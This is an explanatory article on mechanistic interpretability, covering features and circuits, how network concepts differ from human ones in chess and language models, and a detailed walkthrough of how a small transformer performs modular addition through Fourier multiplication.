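# Reverse engineering neural network circuits

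## What it means to reverse engineer a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers that no person chose. Engineers write the outline of the program, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers over many examples until the network does its task well. Reverse engineering a trained network means dividing it into components and working out what each one computes and how together they produce the network's behaviour. A component can be any part, large or small, that an analyst finds useful to study separately. This field is called mechanistic interpretability.

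The field exists because people know a lot about how neural networks are trained but rather little about what they learn. As Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, however, the network's knowledge is stored in millions of numbers. Neel Nanda, a prominent researcher in the area, told the podcast AXRP that the core task is to take a single trained network and understand it, even if that takes a lot of time and effort.

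### A small network, part by part

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, that was small enough to describe in full. Its task is modular addition, in which sums wrap round at a fixed number, as the hours on a clock wrap round at 12. Here the fixed number is 113, so 70 + 50 is 7. The input is three symbols (the first number, the second number and an equals sign), and the network must give the answer at the equals sign.

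A network can only do arithmetic on lists of numbers, so it first looks up each symbol in the embedding, a table that holds 128 numbers for every symbol. Each of the three positions in the input then carries a running list of 128 numbers, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every later part of the network reads from these lists and adds its result back into them.

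The network then applies four attention heads. An attention head moves information from one position to another. It calculates how much information each position should take from each of the others, then adds a transformed copy of that information. The network could not do the task without this step, because the list at the equals sign initially contains no information about the two numbers.

The lists then pass through a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which has 512 neurons in this network. Each neuron multiplies each of the 128 incoming numbers by a separate weight, adds up the products, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. The result is the neuron's activation. The value any other component takes on a particular input is also called an activation. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations change with each new pair of numbers.

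A last table, the unembedding, turns the list at the equals sign into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities, and the model's answer is the one with the highest logit. Together, the tables contain about 226,000 weights, more than half of them in the MLP layer.

Training sets those weights without specifying how to add. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, about 3,800 pairs, and kept the rest to test it on new pairs. The loss measures how badly the network is doing. It is close to zero when the correct answer gets nearly all the probability, and about 4.7 when the network spreads its probability evenly over all 113 answers. At each training step, an algorithm calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss on the training pairs,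 then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The researchers repeated this 40,000 times. They also applied weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step (here by a tenth of a percent), so a weight stays large only if the updates that lower the loss keep increasing it.

### The comparison with compiled programs

Programmers write source code in a language that people can read, with named variables and a visible order of steps. A compiler translates the source into a binary, the machine instructions that a processor runs, and usually discards the names. An engineer who has only the binary can still reconstruct a readable version by working out what the instructions do. Elhage and colleagues describe their aim for transformers in these terms, and *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) develops the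 comparison in detail. The weights correspond to the binary, and the architecture, the fixed plan of layers and connections, corresponds to the processor. Activations correspond to the contents of memory while the program runs, and a neuron, or some combination of neurons, corresponds to a variable.

Olah uses the comparison to explain why there is hope of understanding a neural network. Nobody can understand a large network just by trying inputs, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. The same is true of an operating system, but engineers can still understand one because its code is a finite description of what it does on every input. A network's weights are also a finite description of what it does on every input. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights, and Olah concludes that understanding a network should be at least as hard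 as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

A trained network differs from a compiled program in two ways. Someone wrote the compiled program's source code, so a readable version is known to be possible, but "no human wrote the blueprint" for a network (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*). The network's solution may also rest on quantities that no programmer would have picked. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the name Principle of Explanatory Optimism for the conjecture that people can nevertheless understand the algorithms behind a network's success on new inputs. They argue that the whole project is intractable if the conjecture is false. Successes on small networks are some evidence for it, but it's hard to say how far that evidence applies to large ones.

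The other difficulty is that a network doesn't come with a list of its meaningful parts. A processor's instructions are documented, and most bytes in a program's memory hold a single thing. A network's architecture specifies its layers, heads and neurons, but training doesn't necessarily put one meaningful quantity in each. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. One proposed explanation for such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more properties than it has neurons by spreading each property over many of them.

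A neural network can be hard to explain even though a researcher can record every activation exactly, change any of them, and rerun the network as often as needed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this access to that of a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. Such a physicist might still be unable to explain the weather.

### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives examples such as "this part of the image contains a curve" and "this text is Python code". Some features are tracked by the activation of a single neuron, while others correspond to a direction in the space of activations. For example, the activations of 512 neurons on one input are 512 numbers, which define a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space defines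 a weighted sum of the activations, such as twice neuron 3 minus neuron 40, that measures how strongly the feature is present.

Researchers have struggled to define "feature" exactly. The glossary of Olah and colleagues allows any rule that assigns a number to each input. Olah later found this unsatisfying because it counts an arbitrary mixture such as "car and cat" as a feature just as much as "car". Restricting features to properties that people can name is too narrow, because it excludes anything a network represents that people have not thought of. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predicts the presence of the concept and has a causal effect on what the network does. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers still share no formal definition of the broader term "mechanistic description".

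A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that carry out one identifiable computation. Olah and colleagues built theirs out of features joined by weights, while Barez and colleagues also count circuits whose components are whole attention heads or MLP layers. For example, a car detector in InceptionV1 responds when neurons in earlier layers have detected windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. Each curve detector in the same network draws on simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, through a 5-by-5 grid of weights that covers neighbouring positions in the image. The positive weights lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them, so the shape the neuron detects is visible in the weights.

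On the strength of such cases Olah and colleagues put forward three claims in 2020, which became the founding hypotheses of the field:

- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also rigorously study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form across different networks and tasks. This claim goes by the name universality.

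"Zoom In" calls its three claims speculative and states them strongly on purpose. It compares them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, two of which survive in modern biology and one of which turned out to be badly wrong. The support for the paper's own claims is uneven. It gives seven separate arguments for curve detectors, though other researchers doubted that seemingly meaningful neurons were what they appeared to be, or held that image networks mostly respond to texture. It describes its evidence for universality as only anecdotal: curve detectors and one other kind of low-level detector had turned up in several image networks of different designs. Barez and colleagues still list universality among the field's unproven hypotheses in 2026. If it is false, circuits remain worth studying, but researchers may learn little about one network from studying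 another, and they would have to concentrate on a handful of important ones.

### The working cycle

In practice, reverse engineering is iterative. A researcher picks a behaviour, divides the network into components, proposes a role for each, and tests what the proposal predicts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) groups the work into decomposition, description and validation, and treats every description as a hypothesis until it has been validated. If a test fails, the researcher proposes another role or divides the network differently.

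Research on curve detectors shows how a hypothesis about a neuron can be proposed and tested. Olah and colleagues proposed that certain individual neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 each detect curves of a particular orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. If so, rotating an image of a curve should deactivate one neuron and activate the neuron for the next orientation, and straight lines or sharp corners should produce little response. Both predictions held. The researchers then set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, using only their understanding of the original, and got detectors that behaved much like the trained ones. They could not rule out that something else also activates these neurons on rare occasions.

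Proposing a role for a component is much easier than confirming it. Researchers usually start by collecting the inputs on which the component is most active and looking for a common theme, and they tend to find one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites work by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) on the language model BERT, in which human annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of text the examples came from. Researchers have often found plausible explanations even for directions chosen arbitrarily. The same review criticizes the field for regularly mistaking such hypotheses for conclusions.

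It might seem that good performance settles the matter, at least for a task as plain as addition. But consider two one-line programs for adding modulo 113:

    answer = table[a][b]
    answer = (a + b) % 113

One program for adding two numbers modulo 113 looks up the answer in a stored table of 12,769 entries. Another adds the numbers and takes the remainder after division by 113. The two programs agree on every possible input, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. Test data can rule out a table that contains only the training pairs, because it would fail on all the others. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained on this task turned out to use neither the full table nor the remainder method; it converts the numbers into angles and adds the angles.

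Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that only reproduces a network's outputs from one whose intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. The difference matters for a language model, where any test covers a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, though it may seem academic for a network with only 12,769. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can behave identically while one relies on a robust method and the other on a shortcut that fails in unfamiliar conditions.

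Telling such cases apart takes evidence from inside the network, which researchers gather in several ways. They read the weights and look for the structure that a proposed algorithm would require. They intervene, deleting a component's contribution or copying an activation from one run into another, and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. They save copies of a network during training to follow the mechanism as it forms. Some prove theorems about what a network computes, or about which solutions training favours. Others train new networks, with different starting weights, designs or tasks, and see whether the same mechanism appears. Researchers also test their methods on networks whose algorithms are already known, to see whether the methods recover them. In large language models, where researchers disagree even about what to treat as a component, they survey many candidates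 and trace how some of them work together. Practical use also provides evidence, because a correct account of a network ought to help someone predict, repair or control what the network does.

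## How a network's internal representations can differ from a person's

A person asked for 70 + 50 modulo 113 adds the numbers to get 120, notices that this is more than 113, and subtracts 113 to get 7. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained adds angles instead. It treats 113 as a full turn, so 70 is 70/113 of a turn and 50 is 50/113. Together they make 120/113 of a turn, which points in the same direction as 7/113. The network does this at several frequencies at once. Its method always gives the same answer as the person's, but it doesn't have to check whether the sum has reached 113.

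Training can produce such a method because the loss depends only on the logits. Two sets of weights that give the same logits on every training pair have the same loss, however they compute those logits. Weight decay favours small weights, whether or not they compute quantities that a person would recognise. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) similarly argue that knowing a language model was trained to predict the next word reveals little about how it does so.

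The calculations that are easy for a network also differ from those that are easy for a person. Most people can add 70 and 50 in a second but would struggle to work out the sine of 70/113 of a turn. The network only ever receives 113 different numbers and looks each one up in a table, so, as Nanda explained on AXRP, training can store the values of a sine wave as easily as those of any other function. Each number is a separate entry in the table, and nothing in the input marks 70 as larger than 69 or next to it. After the lookup, the network can easily multiply activations by fixed weights and add the results, but multiplying one activation by another is hard.

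The solution that training reaches most easily may therefore use quantities that no person would choose. Nanda studied the weights for about a week and a half before he understood what this network was doing, and he told AXRP that the algorithm was "emphatically not obvious in foresight". People could still understand it, however. In hindsight it seemed the obvious way for a neural network to do the task, and a researcher at DeepMind had come up with it independently.

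The argument shows only that a network's representations may differ from a person's. Training on human writing can also push a model towards human concepts. Beckmann and Queloz point out that people refer to the Golden Gate Bridge in many ways, and that a model predicts text about it better if all of them lead to the same internal representation. Only experiments can determine how much a given network's representations overlap with a person's.

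### Evidence from chess

Chess is well suited to comparing a network's representations with a person's because people have recorded what they know about it for centuries, and programs now play it better than any person. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the representations that emerged during its training (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022).

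Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts outside that overlap. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers took the line of play that the search ranked best in a position and inferior lines that it had also explored. They then looked for a direction in activation space, using as few neurons as possible, along which the activations at every step of the best line were at least as high as those at the same step of the inferior lines. Such a direction may represent the idea behind the best line.

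Many candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely picked the final version's move in positions exemplifying the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second tested whether a concept was new. They tried to reconstruct the concept's direction from the network's activations on AlphaZero's own games, and again from its activations on grandmasters' games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. "New" here means poorly represented in a sample of grandmaster games, so some players may already know these concepts.

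Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words or told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

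| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51, or from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and note that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. When they tested the earlier version of AlphaZero, they ruled out a similar explanation by also training it on random AlphaZero positions, which helped much less. The test with grandmasters had no such comparison, so the evidence that people learned these particular concepts is considerably weaker than the evidence that another network did.

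In a puzzle for one of the concepts, the grandmaster played a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. A few moves later White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The sacrifice works because the pawn's advance has left Black's king vulnerable; without that advance, White would be losing. Strong players know all of these ideas, and Schut and colleagues suspect that people and AlphaZero differ mainly in which ideas they connect with which positions. They also concede that it isn't clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common. Still, one grandmaster went from solving none of four of them to solving two of four, so a person can apparently start to use a concept that nobody can yet describe.

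A different chess network seems to move away from human concepts as it processes a position. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied an 18-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property of the input from a network's activations, to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre. In layers 2 to 5 the best kind of probe was right about 80–85% of the time, but by layer 15 accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%. The researchers conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations.

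The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. The last layers only have to choose a move, so they may just drop information that is no longer needed. It is also easy to read too much into the high accuracy in the early layers, because those layers are close to a plain description of the board, from which anyone could work out who controls the centre. Accuracy also fell when the researchers took probes trained on ordinary chess and tested them on games with shuffled starting positions (from 84% to 72% for one concept, with the best kind of probe). They take this as a sign that the network memorised patterns, but the probes themselves may have learned patterns specific to ordinary chess.

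### Invisible patterns and missing words

An older example comes from image classifiers, which can misclassify an image after a change so slight that a person barely notices it. Images altered to cause such errors are called adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the alterations exploit patterns that help to predict the class but that people can't perceive, rather than bugs in the network.

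In a key experiment, researchers altered ordinary pictures so that a trained network would assign each one to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled each picture with that class. To a person, the pictures look mislabelled, such as dogs labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still learned to classify unaltered ones. Because the researchers had picked the labels at random, the visible subject of a picture gave no clue to its label, so the new network must have learned from the alterations.

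Later work has narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that these patterns are useful when a network learns from labelled images but much less useful under other kinds of training, which suggests they are more like shortcuts than general properties of images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples don't directly use such patterns and instead reflect weaknesses in one particular set of weights. A network can therefore rely on patterns that people can't see, but its strange responses don't always come from them.

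If networks do use concepts that people lack, ordinary words may describe those concepts badly. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that researchers should coin new words. They assume that people and machines conceptualise the world differently, even where their concepts seem to match. One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron", reported by OpenAI in 2017, whose activation correlates with whether a text is positive or negative. They argue that an invented name would have reminded everyone that what the neuron tracks probably differs from human sentiment in ways that nobody has yet worked out.

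Their method adds one new word to a language model's embedding table and trains only that word's entry, leaving every other weight unchanged. In one experiment, they trained a word on pairs of answers that Google's Gemma model had rated high and low, so that the word would capture what Gemma scores as a good answer. When they asked for an "extremely" good answer in this sense, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The gap is small, partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4. Requests for the opposite could also produce refusals, which were often the answers that Gemma rated lowest.

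In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a new word to make Gemma give single-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the word, one it gave was "lack". They then asked Gemma for "a lack answer", without using the new word, and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity, though a person might also guess that a "lack answer" should have something missing, so the association isn't entirely foreign to people.

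The same experiments partly support the view that existing words are enough. For seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers, the new words closed on average 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the behaviour the researchers wanted. Gemma's plain English descriptions of those words closed 83%. But people had chosen these concepts, so it would be surprising if people couldn't describe them in English.

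### Whether representations converge

Huh and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as networks become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when one learned from images and another from text, because both are modelling the same reality. They tested this by checking whether pictures tend to be close together in an image model's activation space when their captions are close together in a language model's. This agreement grew as the models got better. The hypothesis is related to the universality claim that Olah and colleagues made in 2020.

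Even if different networks learn similar representations, those representations may still differ from a person's. Every network trained on modular addition might use angles, but that would not make angles more natural to a person who adds and subtracts. Similarities between networks may also come from shared training data, which could explain why the word "lack" shortens answers in two different models. Two networks can also represent the same items as similar while using different computations, and reverse engineers want to understand the computation.

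Models that could barely produce a coherent paragraph have given way to models that write good poetry and code, so machine and human concepts clearly overlap more than they did. Hewitt and colleagues argue against the stronger idea that scale will bring the two into line. They think adversarial examples will probably persist, and that superhuman systems will widen the gap because people don't yet know how to do what those systems do. The second reason is not decisive because, as Schut and colleagues note, superhuman performance can come from sheer computing power as well as from new knowledge or new ways of reasoning. A program that beats a grandmaster only by examining more positions needn't contain any concept that the grandmaster lacks.

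### Consequences for the analyst

An analyst reverse engineering the modular-addition network would probably start by looking for the human method, which involves checking whether the sum has reached 113. The analyst might train a probe to predict this from the activations at the equals sign. The probe could well succeed even though the network's method never uses this check, because the activations carry information about both numbers and a flexible enough classifier can compute the answer from them. The analyst might then conclude that the network uses the human concept and stop looking before noticing the angles.

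A probe shows that a network contains some information, but that information may not affect anything the network does. Like Barez and colleagues, Beckmann and Queloz therefore require a feature to have a causal effect. They also require it to help explain why the network succeeds. They cite a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the input mentions or shows the Golden Gate Bridge. That correlation alone would not have met their standard. The feature met it because the model steered conversations on any topic back to the bridge when researchers amplified the feature.

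A failed probe is also hard to interpret. Many probes look for a single direction along which a property increases. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their own search, which makes a similar assumption, may miss concepts encoded in other ways. For example, if a network encodes a number as a point on a circle, there is no direction along which the number steadily increases. An analyst who looked only for such a direction could conclude that the network no longer encoded the number, even though the point's position on the circle specifies it exactly.

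Describing the same activations in different coordinates often makes them easier to understand. For example, a device that multiplies numbers might store 2 as 0.301, 3 as 0.477 and 6 as 0.778. These values look arbitrary to an analyst searching for 2, 3 and 6, until the analyst recognises them as logarithms. The device multiplies 2 by 3 by adding their logarithms, since 0.301 + 0.477 = 0.778. For the modular-addition network, the useful coordinates are the Fourier basis, which expresses any function of a number as a sum of sine and cosine waves. The network's weights look disordered when listed number by number, but in the Fourier basis they involve only a handful of frequencies.

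## Reading the weights of a network trained on modular addition

Nanda and colleagues read their network's weights, recorded its activations, and worked out from these how it adds. The network has a single layer of attention heads and neurons. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026) reran the publicly released copy in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, and it answered all 12,769 pairs correctly. The 112 possible wrong answers for each pair together got, on average, less than a millionth of the probability.

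The method behind these answers consists of sines and cosines, so explaining it takes one piece of mathematics.

### The discrete Fourier transform

The embedding has a row for each number from 0 to 112, so each of its 128 columns is a list of 113 values. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites such a list as a sum of waves:

    value(a) = mean + C₁cos(w₁a) + S₁sin(w₁a) + ... + C₅₆cos(w₅₆a) + S₅₆sin(w₅₆a)

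Here a is the number, and wₖ stands for 2πk/113. Angles are in radians, so 2π is a full turn, and the wave with frequency k goes through exactly k cycles as a runs from 0 to 113. The waves therefore wrap round at 113, just as the sums do. Each wave has the same value at 113 as at 0, at 114 as at 1, and so on.

The frequencies stop at 56 because higher ones add nothing new. At whole numbers, the cosine with frequency 57 takes the same values as the cosine with frequency 56, and the sine only changes sign. That leaves 56 cosines, 56 sines and the mean, which makes 113 coefficients for a list of 113 values.

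We can find one coefficient, say C₁₄, by multiplying each value in the list by cos(w₁₄a), adding up the 113 products, and multiplying the total by 2/113. This works because the products of two different waves add up to zero over the 113 numbers, while the squares of a single wave add up to 113/2. Everything in the list except the cosine with frequency 14 therefore cancels. For the list 3cos(w₁₄a) + 2sin(w₃₅a), the procedure gives 3 for C₁₄, 2 for S₃₅ and zero for the other 111 coefficients.

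The transform works on any list and loses no information, so the existence of a Fourier description of a network's weights is no evidence about the network. The number of coefficients far from zero is what matters. A lookup table might recognise the number 70 with a list that has a 1 for 70 and a 0 for every other number, and that list contains all 56 frequencies in equal strength. Random values also spread over all the frequencies. A list is sparse in the Fourier basis if a handful of frequencies account for nearly all of it, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

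### Addition as rotation

The cosine and sine of an angle are the coordinates of a point on a circle. A network that stores cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa) therefore represents the number a as a point on a circle, at the angle wₖa. Nanda and colleagues call the network's algorithm Fourier multiplication. It has four steps:

1. Look up cos(wₖa), sin(wₖa), cos(wₖb) and sin(wₖb) for a few frequencies k.
2. For each frequency, combine these values into the coordinates of the point for a + b:

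        cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb)
        sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa)cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa)sin(wₖb)

3. For each possible answer c, compare that point with the point for c:

        cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) = cos(wₖ(a + b))cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a + b))sin(wₖc)

4. Add up the results over the frequencies. The total is the logit for c.

All three formulas are standard trigonometric identities. Computing the point for a + b is the hard part for a network, because it requires multiplying a value that depends on a by a value that depends on b. Comparing that point with each answer c is easy, because cos(wₖc) and sin(wₖc) don't depend on the input, so they can be stored in the weights.

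The comparison gives the cosine of an angle, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, only the correct answer among the 113 possible ones meets that condition.

### 70 + 50 in numbers

At frequency 14, adding 1 to a number moves its point by 14/113 of a turn. The number 70 therefore makes 980/113 of a turn, which is eight full turns and 76/113 of another. Its coordinates are about (−0.47, −0.88). The number 50 makes six full turns and 22/113, which puts it at (0.34, 0.94). The identities then give the coordinates of the sum:

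    cosine: (−0.47)(0.34) − (−0.88)(0.94) = 0.67
    sine:   (−0.88)(0.34) + (−0.47)(0.94) = −0.74

This point is 98/113 of a turn around the circle, since 76 + 22 = 98. The number 7 is at the same place, because 14 × 7 = 98. The comparison therefore gives 7 a score of exactly 1.

However, 15 scores 0.998 because its point is almost in the same place as the point for 7. The two numbers differ by 8, and 8 steps at frequency 14 make 112/113 of a turn. Any single frequency has this problem, because the 113 points are evenly spaced round the circle, so every number has two neighbours only 1/113 of a turn away.

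But which numbers are neighbours on the circle depends on the frequency. At frequency 35, the numbers 7 and 15 are on nearly opposite sides, and 15 scores −0.990. The trained network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the scores for the correct answer and three wrong ones are as follows.

| Frequency | c = 7 | c = 8 | c = 15 | c = 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
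| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

Only the correct answer, 7, gets the full score at every frequency. The number 8 is next to 7 in ordinary counting but has one of the lower totals, so the network's near misses differ from the ones a person would make. The best wrong answers are 23 and 104, which are 16 above and 16 below 7 modulo 113. They match 7 well at three of the five frequencies, but their total is only 2.59.

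The size of the gap matters because the probabilities depend on differences between logits. An answer whose logit is 10 higher than another's is about 22,000 times as likely. To get a gap of 10 from frequency 14 alone, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 6,500, but with all five frequencies it would only have to multiply them by a little over 4. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it favours combining several frequencies.

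The trained network gives each frequency its own coefficient, so its actual logits differ from the totals in the table.

### Finding the waves

Tom Lieberum, who co-wrote the paper, noticed early on that the activations in a network trained on modular addition were strikingly periodic. An activation at the equals sign depends on both input numbers, a and b, so an analyst can draw it as a grid with a row for each value of a and a column for each value of b. In one attention head, the grid for attention to the first number repeats with frequency 35. The grid for one neuron repeats with frequency 42. Other heads and neurons show similar patterns.

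Because the activations were periodic, Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to all 128 columns of the embedding and, for each frequency, combined the coefficients into a single size. Only six of the 56 frequencies had a non-negligible size. Five of them also play a significant part in the rest of the network, and the researchers named these the key frequencies. The sixth, frequency 31, is clearly present in the embedding, but Fuentes and colleagues found that the later weights respond to it much more weakly than to the other five.

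The logits are periodic too. Nanda and colleagues showed this with a two-dimensional Fourier transform, which describes a grid as a sum of products of one wave in a and one wave in b. A 113 by 113 grid has 12,769 such terms, including constants, but only 20 were significant in the logits. These were the four products of a sine or cosine of a with a sine or cosine of b, at each of the five key frequencies.

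The small number of frequencies in the network's logits is better evidence for the proposed algorithm than the logits' periodicity, which would appear in any network that adds correctly. A lookup table that gives the correct answer a logit of 1 and every other answer a logit of 0 also has a Fourier transform made up of a constant and terms of the form cos(wₖ(a + b − c)). But the table contains all 56 frequencies in equal strength, whereas the trained network's logits contain only five of them to any significant degree.

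### Variance explained

Saying that five frequencies account for "nearly all" of the logits requires a measure of fit. The usual one is the fraction of variance explained. The analyst takes the actual values and the values that the proposed formula predicts, and calculates

    1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

Suppose four logits are 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a formula predicts 1, 3, 6 and 7. The formula is off by 1 on the third logit and exact on the rest, so its squared errors add up to 1. The mean of the logits is 4, and their squared distances from it are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 20. The formula explains 1 − 1/20, or 95%, of the variance. Predicting the mean every time would explain 0%.

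There is a shortcut for waves. Because waves of different frequencies are orthogonal, the fraction of the variance that one frequency explains equals its share of the total power (the sum of the squared coefficients). *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) uses this shortcut to analyse an image-generating network that learned modular addition from pictures.

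Nanda and colleagues approximated the logits as a sum of five terms, one cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) for each key frequency, with one fitted coefficient per term. With only these five adjustable numbers, the formula explains 95% of the variance in the 113 × 113 × 113 (about 1.44 million) logits. For the lookup table with logits of 0 and 1, any five frequencies would explain only 5/56 of the variance, or about 9%.

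Fuentes and colleagues did a similar calculation on the same network in 2026 and got 96.9%. They first subtracted the average logit for each pair of inputs, which has no effect on the probabilities. They also used a more flexible formula, in which each of the 113 answers could have its own mixture of the waves in a + b. Their figure therefore supports the claim that the logits depend on a + b through five frequencies. The 95% figure tests the stronger claim that the network compares the answers with the sum in exactly the way the algorithm requires.

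The percentage of variance explained shows how closely the formula matches the logits, but not how much the remainder matters to the network's answers. Variance is an average over all the logits, so a formula could explain 95% of it and still miss something that decides the answer for a few hundred pairs.

### What each part of the network does

A formula that fits the logits well describes only the network's output. To show that the network follows the algorithm, the researchers had to identify which components carry out each step.

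The embedding matrix is a lookup table for sines and cosines at the key frequencies. Each of its columns is a mixture of these functions, so each number's row contains the coordinates of its points on the circles.

The attention heads bring the two numbers together at the equals sign. They pay almost no attention to the equals sign itself (between 0.1% and 0.4%), so each head in effect divides its attention between a and b. Nanda and colleagues found that the share going to a closely follows a simple formula:

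    share for a = 0.5 + α(cos(wₖa) − cos(wₖb)) + β(sin(wₖa) − sin(wₖb))

Each head has a single frequency k and its own constants α and β. One head has frequency 35, another has 52, and the other two have 42. The formula explains 97.9% to 99.1% of the variance, depending on the head.

A head multiplies the copy it takes from each number by that number's share. The share for a contains waves in b, and the copy taken from a contains waves in a. Their product therefore includes terms such as cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb), which the algorithm needs to form the point for a + b. In the heads with frequencies 35 and 52, the copy consists almost entirely of waves at the head's own frequency, so these two heads produce the kind of product the algorithm needs.

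The two heads with frequency 42 do something else. Their constants are almost exactly opposite (α is 0.27 in one and −0.26 in the other), so whenever one of them gives a share s to a, the other gives it about 1 − s. They also copy almost the same information. If v(a) and v(b) are the copies, the two heads together add

    s·v(a) + (1 − s)·v(b) + (1 − s)·v(a) + s·v(b) = v(a) + v(b)

The shares cancel, and so do the products, which leaves the waves for both numbers at all five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues conclude that these heads strengthen the key frequencies at the equals sign. They speculate that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that two of the network's heads compensate for this.

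That leaves frequencies 14, 41 and 42 without a head that multiplies their waves, so the neurons must supply those products. A neuron can't multiply two of its inputs directly, but replacing negative totals with zero is enough to produce an approximate product. Suppose a neuron adds x = cos(wₖa) and y = cos(wₖb). If both are 1, the total is 2 and so is the activation. If one is 1 and the other −1, the total is 0. If both are −1, the total is −2, which the neuron replaces with 0. In all of these cases the activation equals

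    ½ + ½x + ½y + ½xy

and the last term is a product. Between these extremes the formula is only approximate. When x and y are both 0, for example, it gives ½ but the neuron gives 0. A large group of neurons with different weights can make up for many of these errors.

Under this picture, a neuron's activation should be a mixture of single waves and products of two waves, all at the same frequency. Nanda and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to every neuron. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single key frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. The neurons therefore fall into groups by frequency, such as the 44 neurons for frequency 14. The weights could have mixed frequencies within each neuron, so this separation is a finding about the network. It also made the analysis much easier by letting the researchers study one frequency at a time.

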